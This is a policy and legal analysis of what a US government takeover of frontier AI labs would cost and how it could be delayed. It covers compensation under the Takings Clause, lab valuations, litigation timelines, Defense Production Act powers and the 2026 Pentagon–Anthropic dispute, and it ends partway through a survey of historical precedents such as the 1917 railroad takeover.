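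A government project that began in January 2027 would spend its first year receiving chips that private companies had ordered in 2025 and 2026. If investors and managers had stopped ordering for six months during the changeover, the gap in deliveries would appear in 2028.

The gap could be large because the leading labs' compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it doubles every six months, so a lab that missed six months of growth would have half the compute it would otherwise have had. By a rough estimate from the speed factor formula, halving research compute slows algorithmic progress to 73 percent of its usual pace (0.5^0.45) and overall progress to about 81 percent. If the lab took a year to catch up, it would lose a little over two months (D = 2.3).

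This is probably an overestimate for a project that pools several labs' chips, since it could move existing machines to its most important work, but it may be an underestimate if the uncertainty lasts longer. Two years of argument in Congress could hold back far more investment than the changeover itself. Some of that investment would be lost even if the takeover never happened, which would slow the private labs as well.

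### Could the Treasury replace the investors?

Supporters of a takeover can answer that the government doesn't need private investors, because the US Treasury can usually borrow more cheaply than any company. It would pay about $5.4 billion a year in interest on $120 billion at 4.5 percent, while shareholders who wanted a 12 percent return would expect $14.4 billion. But the project would be no less likely to fail, and taxpayers would bear the loss instead of investors.

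The government could also guarantee the lab's existing contracts. Under the rules for federal credit, Congress has to provide only the expected loss on a guarantee. If the expected loss were 10 percent, guaranteeing Anthropic's $70.7 billion of near-term commitments would require about $7 billion. An early guarantee might prevent Hallard's spiral, because suppliers and lenders would no longer need to worry about the lab's finances. Hallard agrees that money is usually the government's quickest tool, but he expects the audits and reporting that come with it to slow the research.

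Congress would find it harder to pay for growth year after year. It normally approves spending one year at a time, and it has passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the late 1970s. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies at about the previous year's level and generally forbids new projects. Most agencies can operate that way for a few months, but a lab that had planned to quadruple its compute spending would get only about a quarter of the planned amount.

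Sometimes Congress fails to pass even a continuing resolution, as in autumn 2025, when much of the government shut down for 43 days. Contractor-operated laboratories can often keep working for a while on money left over from earlier years, but a project that stopped for the whole shutdown would lose 1.4 months.

The legal form of the takeover would affect how much of this applied. If the government bought the lab's shares, the company could keep spending its own revenue and would need money from Congress only to cover the shortfall. If an agency took over the assets, it would usually need special permission to sign agreements like Anthropic's, some of which run to 2045, because federal law forbids agencies from promising money that Congress hasn't yet provided.

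Congress can move quickly in an emergency. In 2008 it approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. It can also provide several years of funding at once, as it did in 2022 with $39 billion for chip factories. OpenAI and Anthropic's compute would cost about three times that $39 billion in a single year.

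## What would the government owe the owners?

The government would also have to pay for the labs themselves. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars it from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Judges let Congress decide almost entirely what counts as public use, so a national AI project would easily qualify. The owners and the government would argue about which parts of a lab count as property and how much each part is worth.

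The government would usually owe the owners fair market value, which is the cash that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the government owes only for value that one owner could transfer to another. The government doesn't pay for the founders' attachment to their company, or pay extra because it needs the property more than other buyers do. If officials believed that Anthropic's models would decide a contest with China, that would raise the compensation only if private investors believed it too and would pay more for the company as a result.

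### Weights and code

A lab protects its weights mainly by keeping them secret and relying on trade secret law. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas weights come out of a mathematical process. Patents cover few of the improvements that make one model better than another.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on test data, which it had to give to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. The agency could then use the data to assess competitors' products and publish much of it. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the government had promised at the time. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed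 secrecy for data that qualified as trade secrets, so the agency would be taking Monsanto's property if it broke that guarantee without adequate payment. Monsanto had no claim for the periods before and after, when it had no such guarantee.

A government that simply seized a lab's weights would almost certainly have to pay. It might try to avoid paying by making labs hand over their weights as a condition of selling AI services, and warning them that it could use the weights. Musser reports that scholars disagree about whether such a condition would be constitutional. In a 2015 case that helps the owners, the Supreme Court refused to let the government demand part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest.

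The amount owed would depend on what the lab could still do with its weights. If the government copied them for military use and left the lab alone, the lab would lose little. If it gave them to a competitor, the lab would lose exclusive access, which the Court in *Monsanto* treated as the source of a trade secret's value. If it also stopped the lab from using them, the lab would lose its whole business. Government lawyers would probably point to the cost of replacing the weights. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $200 million on rented H100s. The owners' lawyers would point to $17.0 billion of revenue in a single quarter.

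Musser notes that some emergency takings require no payment, but that exception probably wouldn't cover a project meant to build better AI. *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* (Merrill, 2025) contrasts two wartime cases. The government had to pay for steamboats it seized to carry goods for the Union army, but not for oil facilities it destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. By the same reasoning, the government might owe nothing for deleting weights that spies were about to steal, but it would owe for weights it took to use.

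California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argued in a federal court in California that this took its trade secrets without compensation. Before the ruling, Hattingh (2026) explained in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* why the company would struggle. A lab can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries. On March 4, 2026, the court refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that the summary threatened any trade secret. In June, Musser reported that xAI's appeal was pending.

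The ruling against xAI doesn't help a government that wants to take the weights without paying. xAI lost because the state had asked for so little. Weights and training code are much closer to the specific, "nuts and bolts" information that Hattingh thinks companies can most easily claim protection for.

### Seizing a lab for a time

A temporary seizure could cost far less than a purchase. In November 1942 the army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha. It kept most of the 180 workers, with one of the Kimball brothers as manager, and ran the plant for military personnel until March 1946. The family had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and about $46,000 for unusual wear on the machinery. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the family could also claim for the business it had lost, if it could prove what a buyer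 would have paid for temporary control of that business.

The family had asked for the difference between the property's value when the army took it and its value when the army gave it back. The Court refused and said the right measure was rent. Under that rule, the government could owe far less for a fast-growing lab. A tenant who ran Anthropic for the second and third quarters of 2026 would have earned its combined operating profit of about $407 million, or 0.02 percent of its stock market value. The owners could argue that a tenant would have earned much more by spending less on new models. Even so, most of the share price reflects growth that would come after a short-term lease ended. If the government returned Anthropic after a year, behind its competitors and worth half as much, the owners might be unable to recover most of the loss.

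When the government permanently takes a building and the owner can reopen elsewhere, it pays for the building but not for the business. If it intends to carry on the business itself, as cities have done with water companies, it must also pay for the value of a working business. A project that took a lab's weights, code and leases in order to run them would fall under the second rule, so the government couldn't lower the price by valuing each asset separately.

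A seized company may also lose money while the government runs it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a mine that the government had operated from May to October 1943 to prevent a strike. The mine lost about $36,000, and a lower court had awarded the owner $2,241 of that, mainly for a wage increase that a federal board had ordered. The Supreme Court upheld the award, but the majority disagreed about why. Four justices thought that a government running a business must bear all the losses, just as it would normally keep the profits. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for losses it caused.

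On either view, the government would probably have to pay if customers left a lab because of the seizure. If Anthropic lost half its quarterly revenue and couldn't cut its costs, the extra loss would be about $8.5 billion a quarter.

### Suppliers, customers and staff

Many people who lost money in a takeover would get no compensation. In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The government then requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia put its loss at $990,000. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property, but held that the government had ended it without taking it and therefore owed nothing.

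Businesses that build their products on Claude would be in Omnia's position if the project stopped serving customers. A cloud company would be in the same position if the government took a lab's assets but did not take over its lease. The cloud company could try to collect from the old lab, which would have the compensation money but might argue that the seizure had made it impossible to perform the contract.

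The government would have to pay if it kept a contract for its own benefit. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), a federal agency had taken over an unfinished ship. It also got the use of the customer's payments and plans and the low price in the customer's contract. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had put itself in the customer's place and taken the contract. A lab could make the same argument if the government took over its cheap leases on computers. A lease is worth roughly:

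(market rent − contract rent) × time remaining

Suppose Anthropic pays $2.60 an hour for each of a million H100 equivalents that would now rent for $2.95. Its leases would be worth about $3 billion for each remaining year. A government that bought the shares wouldn't pay this separately, since the share price already includes it.

The wording of a lease could also eliminate the claim. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant had signed away its right to compensation by agreeing to a lease that ended automatically if the government took the building.

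Employees who already own shares would get the same price as other shareholders. They would have a weaker claim to stock awards they hadn't yet earned by staying. Nobody can sell such awards, so they have no market price. The *Omnia* opinion also compares a requisition to drafting an employee into the army, which ends the employment contract without taking it. But if the government bought all the shares, the company would still owe whatever its award agreements promised.

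A court might not require the government to pay for these awards, but doing so would cost little compared with the rest of the bill. Anthropic's awards cost $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $4.4 billion, which is 0.25% of the company's market value. If the government paid in cash on the original dates, staff would still have a reason to stay.

### The price of one lab

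Anthropic is the easiest lab to value because investors trade its shares every day. It sold shares to the public at $83, and they closed 17 percent higher on their first day of trading, November 19, 2026. That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press, which implies about 18 billion shares. By December 4, the shares were trading about 45 percent above the offer price, Fortune reported.

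| Price used | Per share | All shares | A year's interest at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | About $1.5 trillion | $60 billion |
| Close on November 19 | $97 | About $1.75 trillion | $70 billion |
| December 4 | $120 | About $2.2 trillion | $87 billion |

Courts normally base compensation on the property's value on the day of the taking. Waiting from November 19 to December 4 would have raised the compensation owed by about $420 billion, and each $1 increase in the share price adds $18 billion.

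Both sides would have reasons to reject the market price. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of its shares in the offering, so the government could argue that the price would fall sharply if the other owners tried to sell too. The owners could reply that buyers often pay 20 to 40 percent above the market price for an entire company. A 30 percent premium would add $525 billion.

The government might also try to deduct any value that its own plans had created. The leading case, *United States v. Cors* (1949), concerns an old steam tug that a man named Cors bought from the Coast Guard in March 1942 for $2,875 and spent about $5,700 repairing. The government requisitioned the tug that October and offered $9,000. A lower court valued it at $15,500 on the open market, of which $5,000 came from wartime harbour traffic and the government's need for ships. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government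 needn't pay the part of a price that its own urgent demand had created, which it called "hold-up value", and sent the case back for a calculation.

The calculation didn't reduce what the government owed. The government had acquired only 5 percent of the New York Harbor tugs that did the same kind of work, so the U.S. Court of Claims decided in 1951 that these acquisitions had a negligible effect on the price. The court also refused to deduct the value that the busy wartime harbour added to the tug, although federal spending had caused much of the traffic. Cors received the full $15,500, plus 4 percent a year on the unpaid balance.

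If the government took over Anthropic, it could probably exclude from what it owed any jump in the share price that followed news of the takeover. If it had seized OpenAI first and OpenAI's customers had moved to Anthropic, it might also be able to exclude the resulting rise in Anthropic's price, since the rule covers price rises caused by earlier takings of similar property. It would have little chance of excluding the value added by investors' general enthusiasm for AI.

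News of a takeover could also push the price down. Under federal policy, an agency buying land is supposed to ignore any fall in value that the planned project caused, and Anthropic's shareholders would ask for the same treatment. Losses from ordinary regulation are harder to recover, because under *Omnia* owners generally have no claim for the side effects of lawful government action. The export controls of June 2026 took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days. If the government imposed such controls for a year and then bought the company, it might pay far less, unless the owners could prove that the government had meant to drive down the price.

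The government would owe interest until it paid. Cors waited more than eight years for his final judgment. On a debt of $1.75 trillion, eight years at 4 percent would add $560 billion. The government can avoid most of this by paying its own estimate at the start, as it does with land. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government deposited $2,550 with a court for a tract with three owners, who each drew $850 before a jury decided the final price. If the Treasury deposited $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and a court later settled on $1.75 trillion, the Treasury would owe interest only on the remaining $250 billion, or $10 billion a year.

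### The price of several labs

The other labs are harder to value. OpenAI hadn't listed its shares by early December 2026, but its $122 billion private funding round had valued it at about $850 billion. The table uses that valuation as OpenAI's low figure. Google DeepMind has never had a price of its own. OpenAI's other figures and all of DeepMind's are guesses based on Anthropic's value.

| Trillions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
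|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 0.85 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| All three | 2.85 | 3.95 | 5.7 |

The middle total is more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. Borrowing that much at 4 percent would cost nearly $160 billion a year, more than the about $120 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic need for compute. If Alphabet refused to separate DeepMind from the rest of its business and the government took all of Alphabet, the price would rise by trillions, because Alphabet was worth roughly $3.4 trillion after its shares fell in October.

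The government would own the labs in return for compensating their owners. If it paid $4 trillion and the labs kept their value, it could sell them later and recover the money. If they were worth only $3 trillion under public management, taxpayers would have lost $1 trillion. The cost to the public therefore depends mostly on how much value the takeover destroys through lost staff, customers and time.

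### Taking half the stock without paying

In June, Senator Sanders announced a plan to acquire the labs without paying for them, through a one-time 50 percent tax payable in shares. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven 2026) says that under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and push for others. Half of Anthropic was worth about $875 billion at the end of its first day of trading.

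Sanders argues that the companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, journalism, computer code and research, mostly without permission or payment. He wrote in the New York Times that "it's time for us to reclaim it."

The law professor Ilya Somin replied in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the plan is an uncompensated taking. Stock is private property, he argues, and a government that seizes half of someone's house has still taken property. He rejects the idea that calling the seizure a tax makes it legal, because the government could then take any home or business as a one-time tax payable in kind. He also thinks Sanders's justification would cover almost anything, since nearly every product depends on knowledge that other people built up. Writers whose work the companies used illegally can sue for damages, and the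 plan would give them nothing directly.

The case for treating the plan as a tax starts from the settled rule that taxes are not takings. Somin accepts that the line between the two can be fuzzy. Merrill doesn't discuss Sanders, but he offers a way to draw that line. In his view, the government owes compensation when it takes property to use as a building block in a public project. Taxes fall outside this rule because money isn't a building block, and a payment in goods can sometimes count as a tax too. For example, he would presume a taking if a state took a tenth of oyster farmers' shells to restore public oyster beds, but a tax if it took a tenth of their raw oysters to sell for revenue and people in the area used oysters in place of cash.

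By Merrill's test, a fund that quickly sold its shares and spent the money on public services would have a reasonable defence, because listed shares are easy to turn into cash. A fund that kept the shares and used the votes to direct the labs would be more like the state restoring its oyster beds. Sanders wants control as well as revenue, so the test seems to count against him.

Congress could levy the tax in cash and let companies choose to pay in stock, which might answer Somin's objection. But a tax on owning shares might count as a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Somin thinks the Trump administration's use of subsidies and regulatory pressure to gain stakes in companies is also legally doubtful, though less obviously unconstitutional than outright confiscation.

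### Owners of a failing lab

If a lab were about to go bankrupt, its owners might get nothing. The insurer AIG was close to bankruptcy in September 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion, and the government received a majority stake in return, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). Starr, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued for more than $40 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders, according to Compass Lexecon (2017), a consultancy that worked for the government on the case.

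The trial judge agreed with Starr that the government had acquired the stake in AIG illegally, but awarded no money. AIG would have gone bankrupt without the rescue, so its shareholders had lost nothing, as the law firm Mintz (2017) explains. The appeal court then held that the shareholders couldn't bring the claim at all, because the right to sue over the stake belonged to AIG, which had decided not to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

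The trial ruling is relevant to the proposal by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if the markets rejected them, because by then the companies' shares might be worth very little. The appeal ruling could matter even for a healthy lab. Owners could sue if the government took their existing shares. But if it made the company issue new shares, as it did with AIG, the claim might belong to the company, and the government could soon be choosing the company's directors. Senator Sanders's tax could raise the same problem if companies paid it in new stock.

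### When payment would cost time

The government doesn't have to pay the owners before it takes over a lab. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that payment can follow a lawful taking as long as the owners can sue for it afterwards, which the federal Tucker Act generally lets them do. A permanent fund pays court judgments against the United States, so Congress wouldn't normally need to vote on an award. Litigation over trillions of dollars could last for years while the training runs continued, unless the owners persuaded a judge that the government had no authority for the takeover.

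Congress might still want to agree on a price first. A six-month debate wouldn't have to interrupt the labs' work, though it could discourage investors from ordering new chips. The loss would be larger if the government halted the labs' work while it listed and valued their assets. Buying shares avoids most of this valuation, because the stock market has already priced the company as a whole.

A valuation dispute would also take up some researchers' time, since lawyers would want to question the people who know what the models and code are worth. If 50 senior people at a lab of 1,000 researchers spent a fifth of their time on the case for a year, the lab would lose 1 percent of its research labour. By the speed factor formula, that would set it back by only a day or two. The loss could be several times larger if everyone else relied on those 50 people. Congress could reduce the loss by sending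 disputes to arbitrators first, as the pesticide law in *Monsanto* did. Musser recommends the same approach for AI disclosure rules.

The government would probably lose more time if it tried to underpay. Staff who expected to lose their stock awards might leave, suppliers might refuse to cooperate, and owners would have more reason to fight in court. Offering 10 percent above the market price for Anthropic would cost taxpayers an extra $175 billion, but the project might start sooner.

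## Could lawsuits stop or delay a takeover?

A lawsuit over the price wouldn't normally interrupt a lab's work. But owners who think the government had no legal power to take the lab can ask a court for an injunction ordering officials to stop. A president who seized a lab without Congress's approval could face an injunction within weeks.

### Why a claim for payment doesn't stop the work

The Tucker Act sends most large claims for money against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but generally can't order officials to give property back. Owners who want an injunction have to go to an ordinary federal court and pass a four-part test, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out. They must show that they have suffered an irreparable injury, that money wouldn't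 make up for it, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction wouldn't harm the public interest. Owners whose only complaint is an unpaid bill fail the test, because money would make up for their loss.

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A Pennsylvania township had ordered landowners to let the public visit graveyards on their land, and one of them, Rose Mary Knick, sued. The Court let her take her claim for compensation straight to federal court. But Chief Justice Roberts added that judges have no basis for blocking a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to get paid. The Tucker Act normally provides a way to get compensation from the federal government.

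This rule protects only officials who had the legal power to take the property. In 1952 the government argued that steel companies whose mills it had seized could simply sue for damages. The Supreme Court replied that owners might be unable to recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and that the harm from having someone else run a business is hard to measure. A lab's owners could make a stronger version of this argument, since nobody could say afterwards what a few months' lead over competitors had been worth.

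### The steel seizure

President Truman seized the steel mills on the evening of April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike over wages that the steelworkers' union had planned for the next day. The union called off the strike.

The companies sued at once. On April 9 one judge refused to block the order, but on April 29 Judge David Pine ruled that the seizure was illegal, and he issued an injunction the next day. About 600,000 steelworkers walked out after his ruling. The appeals court suspended the injunction within hours, and the union sent its members back to work on May 2. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, without waiting for the appeals court's decision. On June 2, 55 days after Truman's order, it ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

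Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to settle labour disputes. Two statutes allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions.

Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress has said about them:

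- If Congress has approved the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on the circumstances.
- If the action goes against Congress's stated or implied wishes, the president's power is at its lowest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group.

The seizure itself disrupted little production. The mills stopped when the courts undid it, first for about three days after Judge Pine's ruling and then for 53 days after the Supreme Court's, until the companies and the union settled on July 24. They stopped because Truman's order had only postponed a strike, so a court ruling wouldn't necessarily stop work at an AI lab. Many of the lab's staff might welcome the old owners back. But by then the project might have merged several labs' models, code and chips, and work could stop while engineers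 separated them.

### With or without an act of Congress

An act of Congress would put the takeover in the group where Jackson considered presidential power strongest. President Wilson acted under a statute when he took control of the railroads in 1917. Owners could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. If it named a single company, they could call it a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids.

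Richard Nixon tried that argument after Congress passed a law in 1974 to keep his presidential papers and tapes in government hands. The Supreme Court rejected it in 1977, and the government kept the papers throughout. His claim for payment lasted until 2000, six years after his death, when the government settled it for $18 million. A lab's owners could likewise expect to lose fairly early on the takeover itself and to argue over money for much longer.

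Without a new statute, the president would probably declare an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration only activates powers that Congress has written into other laws, and none of them clearly allows the government to take ownership of an American AI company. The government could argue that Congress has never addressed the seizure of AI labs, which would put the order in the "zone of twilight", where the president's authority is uncertain, and that judges should defer to the president on foreign threats. The owners could respond that the original Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition property and that Congress let this power lapse in 1953, which a court might well read as a refusal to let the president seize companies.

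The government has a better argument under the draft law of 1948. One section, still in force, lets the president place compulsory orders for things the armed forces need and take possession of a plant only after its owner refuses to fill one. The lab's lawyers would dispute whether a model counts as one of the "articles or materials" the section covers. Even if the government won, it would get possession of the facility to fill its orders but would not own the company.

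### What the Defense Production Act allows

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum on powers the government already has, explains that Congress has let four of the Act's seven original parts lapse. The surviving parts let the government:

- make a company fill priority orders for national defence before its other contracts;
- allocate materials, services and facilities, a power that presidents haven't used since the Cold War and whose limits are uncertain;
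- offer subsidies, loans and purchase commitments to expand production;
- demand information from companies;
- approve agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust suits;
- hire experts outside the normal civil service rules, at higher pay.

These powers could support a government project, but none of them lets officials take a company's shares or model weights or replace its directors. So Spencer Ackerman's proposal to nationalize the labs under the Act would probably fail in court.

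The Act would be more useful for securing compute from cloud companies and chipmakers. A company that broke another contract to comply would be protected from damages. But recent presidents have been cautious with these powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used priority orders to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies, but the Biden administration never used the allocation power.

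It is less clear whether a priority order could make a lab change its product. The regulations generally require a company to accept an order for something it already sells, but the company can reject one from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that its limits on how customers use a model are regular terms, and that it doesn't sell a model without them.

The Act isn't permanent either. Its 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so a project that depended on it would need Congress's support every few years.

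### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to testing these limits in February 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

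Anthropic refused on February 26, and Hegseth chose the designation. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that Hegseth made two designations under different statutes. The company challenged them in separate courts, a district court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* and its Clearinghouse companion page on the Washington case record these steps:

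| Date in 2026 | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
| April 8 | | The court refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
| May 19 | | The judges hear arguments |
| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims and makes the block permanent | |
| September 25 | | The court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
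| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued in October that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against the March injunction was also unresolved in October. Nine months after the two designations, Anthropic had defeated one and was still fighting the other.

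The table gives a fair idea of how fast courts can act on an AI lab. The first emergency ruling took 17 days in California and 30 in Washington. Full decisions took 171 and 200 days, even though the Washington case was on a fast schedule. The steel companies got an injunction in three weeks and a final answer in eight, but only because the Supreme Court hurried. It might hurry again for a seizure worth trillions of dollars, but if it didn't, the uncertainty could last more than a year.

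The two courts also weighed the government's interests very differently. In April the D.C. Circuit contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one of them, using the Defense Production Act, would have treated the company as essential to national security.

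A president who seized a lab during a crisis with China would certainly cite the April order, but that case was about whom the military buys from. A seizure would look more like *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court struck down Truman's order to seize steel mills even though the country was fighting the Korean War.

Anthropic lost its one claim based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had cited only a few purchasing laws in passing and hadn't shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Lin also relied on a 1994 Supreme Court decision holding that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution.

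The owners of a seized lab would have a stronger claim, because a president has far more say over what agencies buy than over who owns private companies. But the 1994 decision would give the government a reason to base its order on a statute, even a poorly fitting one. The owners would then have to argue mainly about what the statute means.

The dispute is less useful for estimating lost work, because the government never took control of Anthropic's staff or computers. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Government lawyers pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that it hadn't suffered. Judge Lin answered that her injunction had restored normal conditions. Investors' calm that spring is weaker evidence of how they would react to a seizure,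 because a court was blocking the harshest measures for most of that time.

### Other claims

**Free speech** was central to Anthropic's victory in California. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, and cited posts by Trump and Hegseth as evidence. The D.C. Circuit, however, rejected the company's free speech claim. If the government seized one outspoken lab and left its competitors alone, the owners could argue retaliation and ask for an injunction, even if a statute allowed the seizure. Retaliation would be much harder to argue if Congress took over every frontier lab under the same rules.

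Judge Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A government could meet that requirement with a short hearing before the takeover, which would delay it by a few weeks but wouldn't interrupt any work.

**Foreign investors** may have rights under treaties. Singapore's state investment fund GIC owns part of Anthropic, and the US-Singapore trade agreement lets investors take expropriation claims to international arbitrators. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, is based in Japan, which has no similar arbitration agreement with the United States. Arbitrators usually award money after several years, and they couldn't force American officials to give up a lab. These claims would add to the cost of a takeover but probably wouldn't delay it.

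Cloud companies could cause more trouble because they control the chips the lab uses. If a lease let Google or Amazon cancel when the lab changed hands, either company could threaten to cut off the chips during the contract dispute. The government could respond with a priority order under the Defense Production Act, which the cloud company might also challenge. A judge would probably keep the existing service running during the case, but the project might still have to wait for additional chips.

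### When the work would stop

The timeline below assumes that the government takes control of the companies, keeps their managers and staff, and doesn't order a halt of its own. The dates for court rulings come from the steel and Anthropic cases.

| Time since the takeover | With a statute | Without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Work continues under government control | Work continues under government control |
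| 2–4 weeks | A judge probably refuses an injunction, and work continues | A judge may well grant an injunction. **Work could stop** while control returns to the owners |
| Days or weeks later | Work continues | An appeals court may suspend the injunction. **Work could stop again** if control has already changed |
| 2–7 months | A court probably upholds the law, and work continues | A higher court rules. If the government loses, **work stops** while engineers separate the merged labs |
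| Several years | Owners and the government argue about the price, and work continues | Owners claim compensation for the seizure, and work continues |

If the owners won an injunction before officials took control, the lab would keep working as a private company. The worst outcome would be for control to keep changing. Suppose a judge returns a lab to its owners, an appeals court gives it back to the government, and the Supreme Court rules for the owners six months after the seizure. If each change stopped work for a week and the uncertainty slowed research by 10 percent throughout, the lab would lose about 1.3 months (D = 1.3), with no faster project to make up the loss.

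The government could limit the damage by keeping the labs separate until the courts ruled, but that would delay the benefit of pooling their chips. At a speed factor of 1.2, the project would lose another 1.2 months of progress by waiting six months.

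## How long did earlier government takeovers disrupt the work?

No government has taken over a frontier AI lab, so there is no direct evidence of how long the work would be delayed. The closest evidence comes from organisations in the United States that came under new control while people still depended on them. In some cases the work hardly paused, but in the worst one, a laboratory lost about two thirds of its staff and took a year to stabilise.

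### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

By late 1917 the railroads could no longer move everything the war in Europe required. Financial History (2024) reports that more than 180,000 loaded freight cars were stuck at East Coast ports in early November, while shippers elsewhere were 148,000 empty cars short. The companies wanted to pool their equipment, but federal rules prohibited it and the attorney general wouldn't promise to overlook violations. According to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, the railroads' own managers then asked the government to run the lines as one system.

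President Wilson took control of the railroads on December 26, 1917, and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge. Seven months later, McAdoo (1918) reported in *Report to the President* that the railroads had about 1.7 million workers in 2,905 companies. He divided the country into regions and chose experienced railroad executives to run them, who had to give up their positions at their old companies. The company presidents who stayed looked after the shareholders and had no say in running the trains.

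Trains kept running throughout the takeover. The new administration pooled locomotives, freight cars and terminals, ignored shippers' preferred routes when another was faster, and let railroads use each other's tracks. Traffic didn't improve at once. January 1918 was bitterly cold, and the government closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days to save coal. But the congestion had begun before the takeover and eased during the spring, so it is hard to identify any months of work lost to the change of control itself.

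Old rivalries did cause friction. The executive who first ran the eastern lines came from the New York Central, and he diverted traffic to it from its great competitor, the Pennsylvania Railroad. The Pennsylvania's managers deeply resented taking his orders. Putting OpenAI's managers in charge of Anthropic's researchers, or the reverse, could cause similar friction.

The government guaranteed the railroad owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover. Financial History says it paid them just over $1 billion in total. That seems too low for 26 months, because the companies had been earning roughly $900 million a year, and the figure may be the government's net loss instead. When private operation resumed on March 1, 1920, the government guaranteed profits for another six months and also agreed to provide more than $530 million, according to *U.S. Government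 Seizes Railroads*.

Martorelli (2024) calls the railroad takeover "reasonably successful", a more useful verdict than McAdoo's report on his own work. The takeover is also the only one of these cases in which the government merged competitors to get more out of their equipment, as an AI project would. But the labs' equipment would be harder to pool, because their code is tied to particular chips, whereas a freight car works equally well for any railroad. Railroad workers also had few other places to use their skills, and the government wanted them to do the same job as before.

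### The Army and the bomb, 1942

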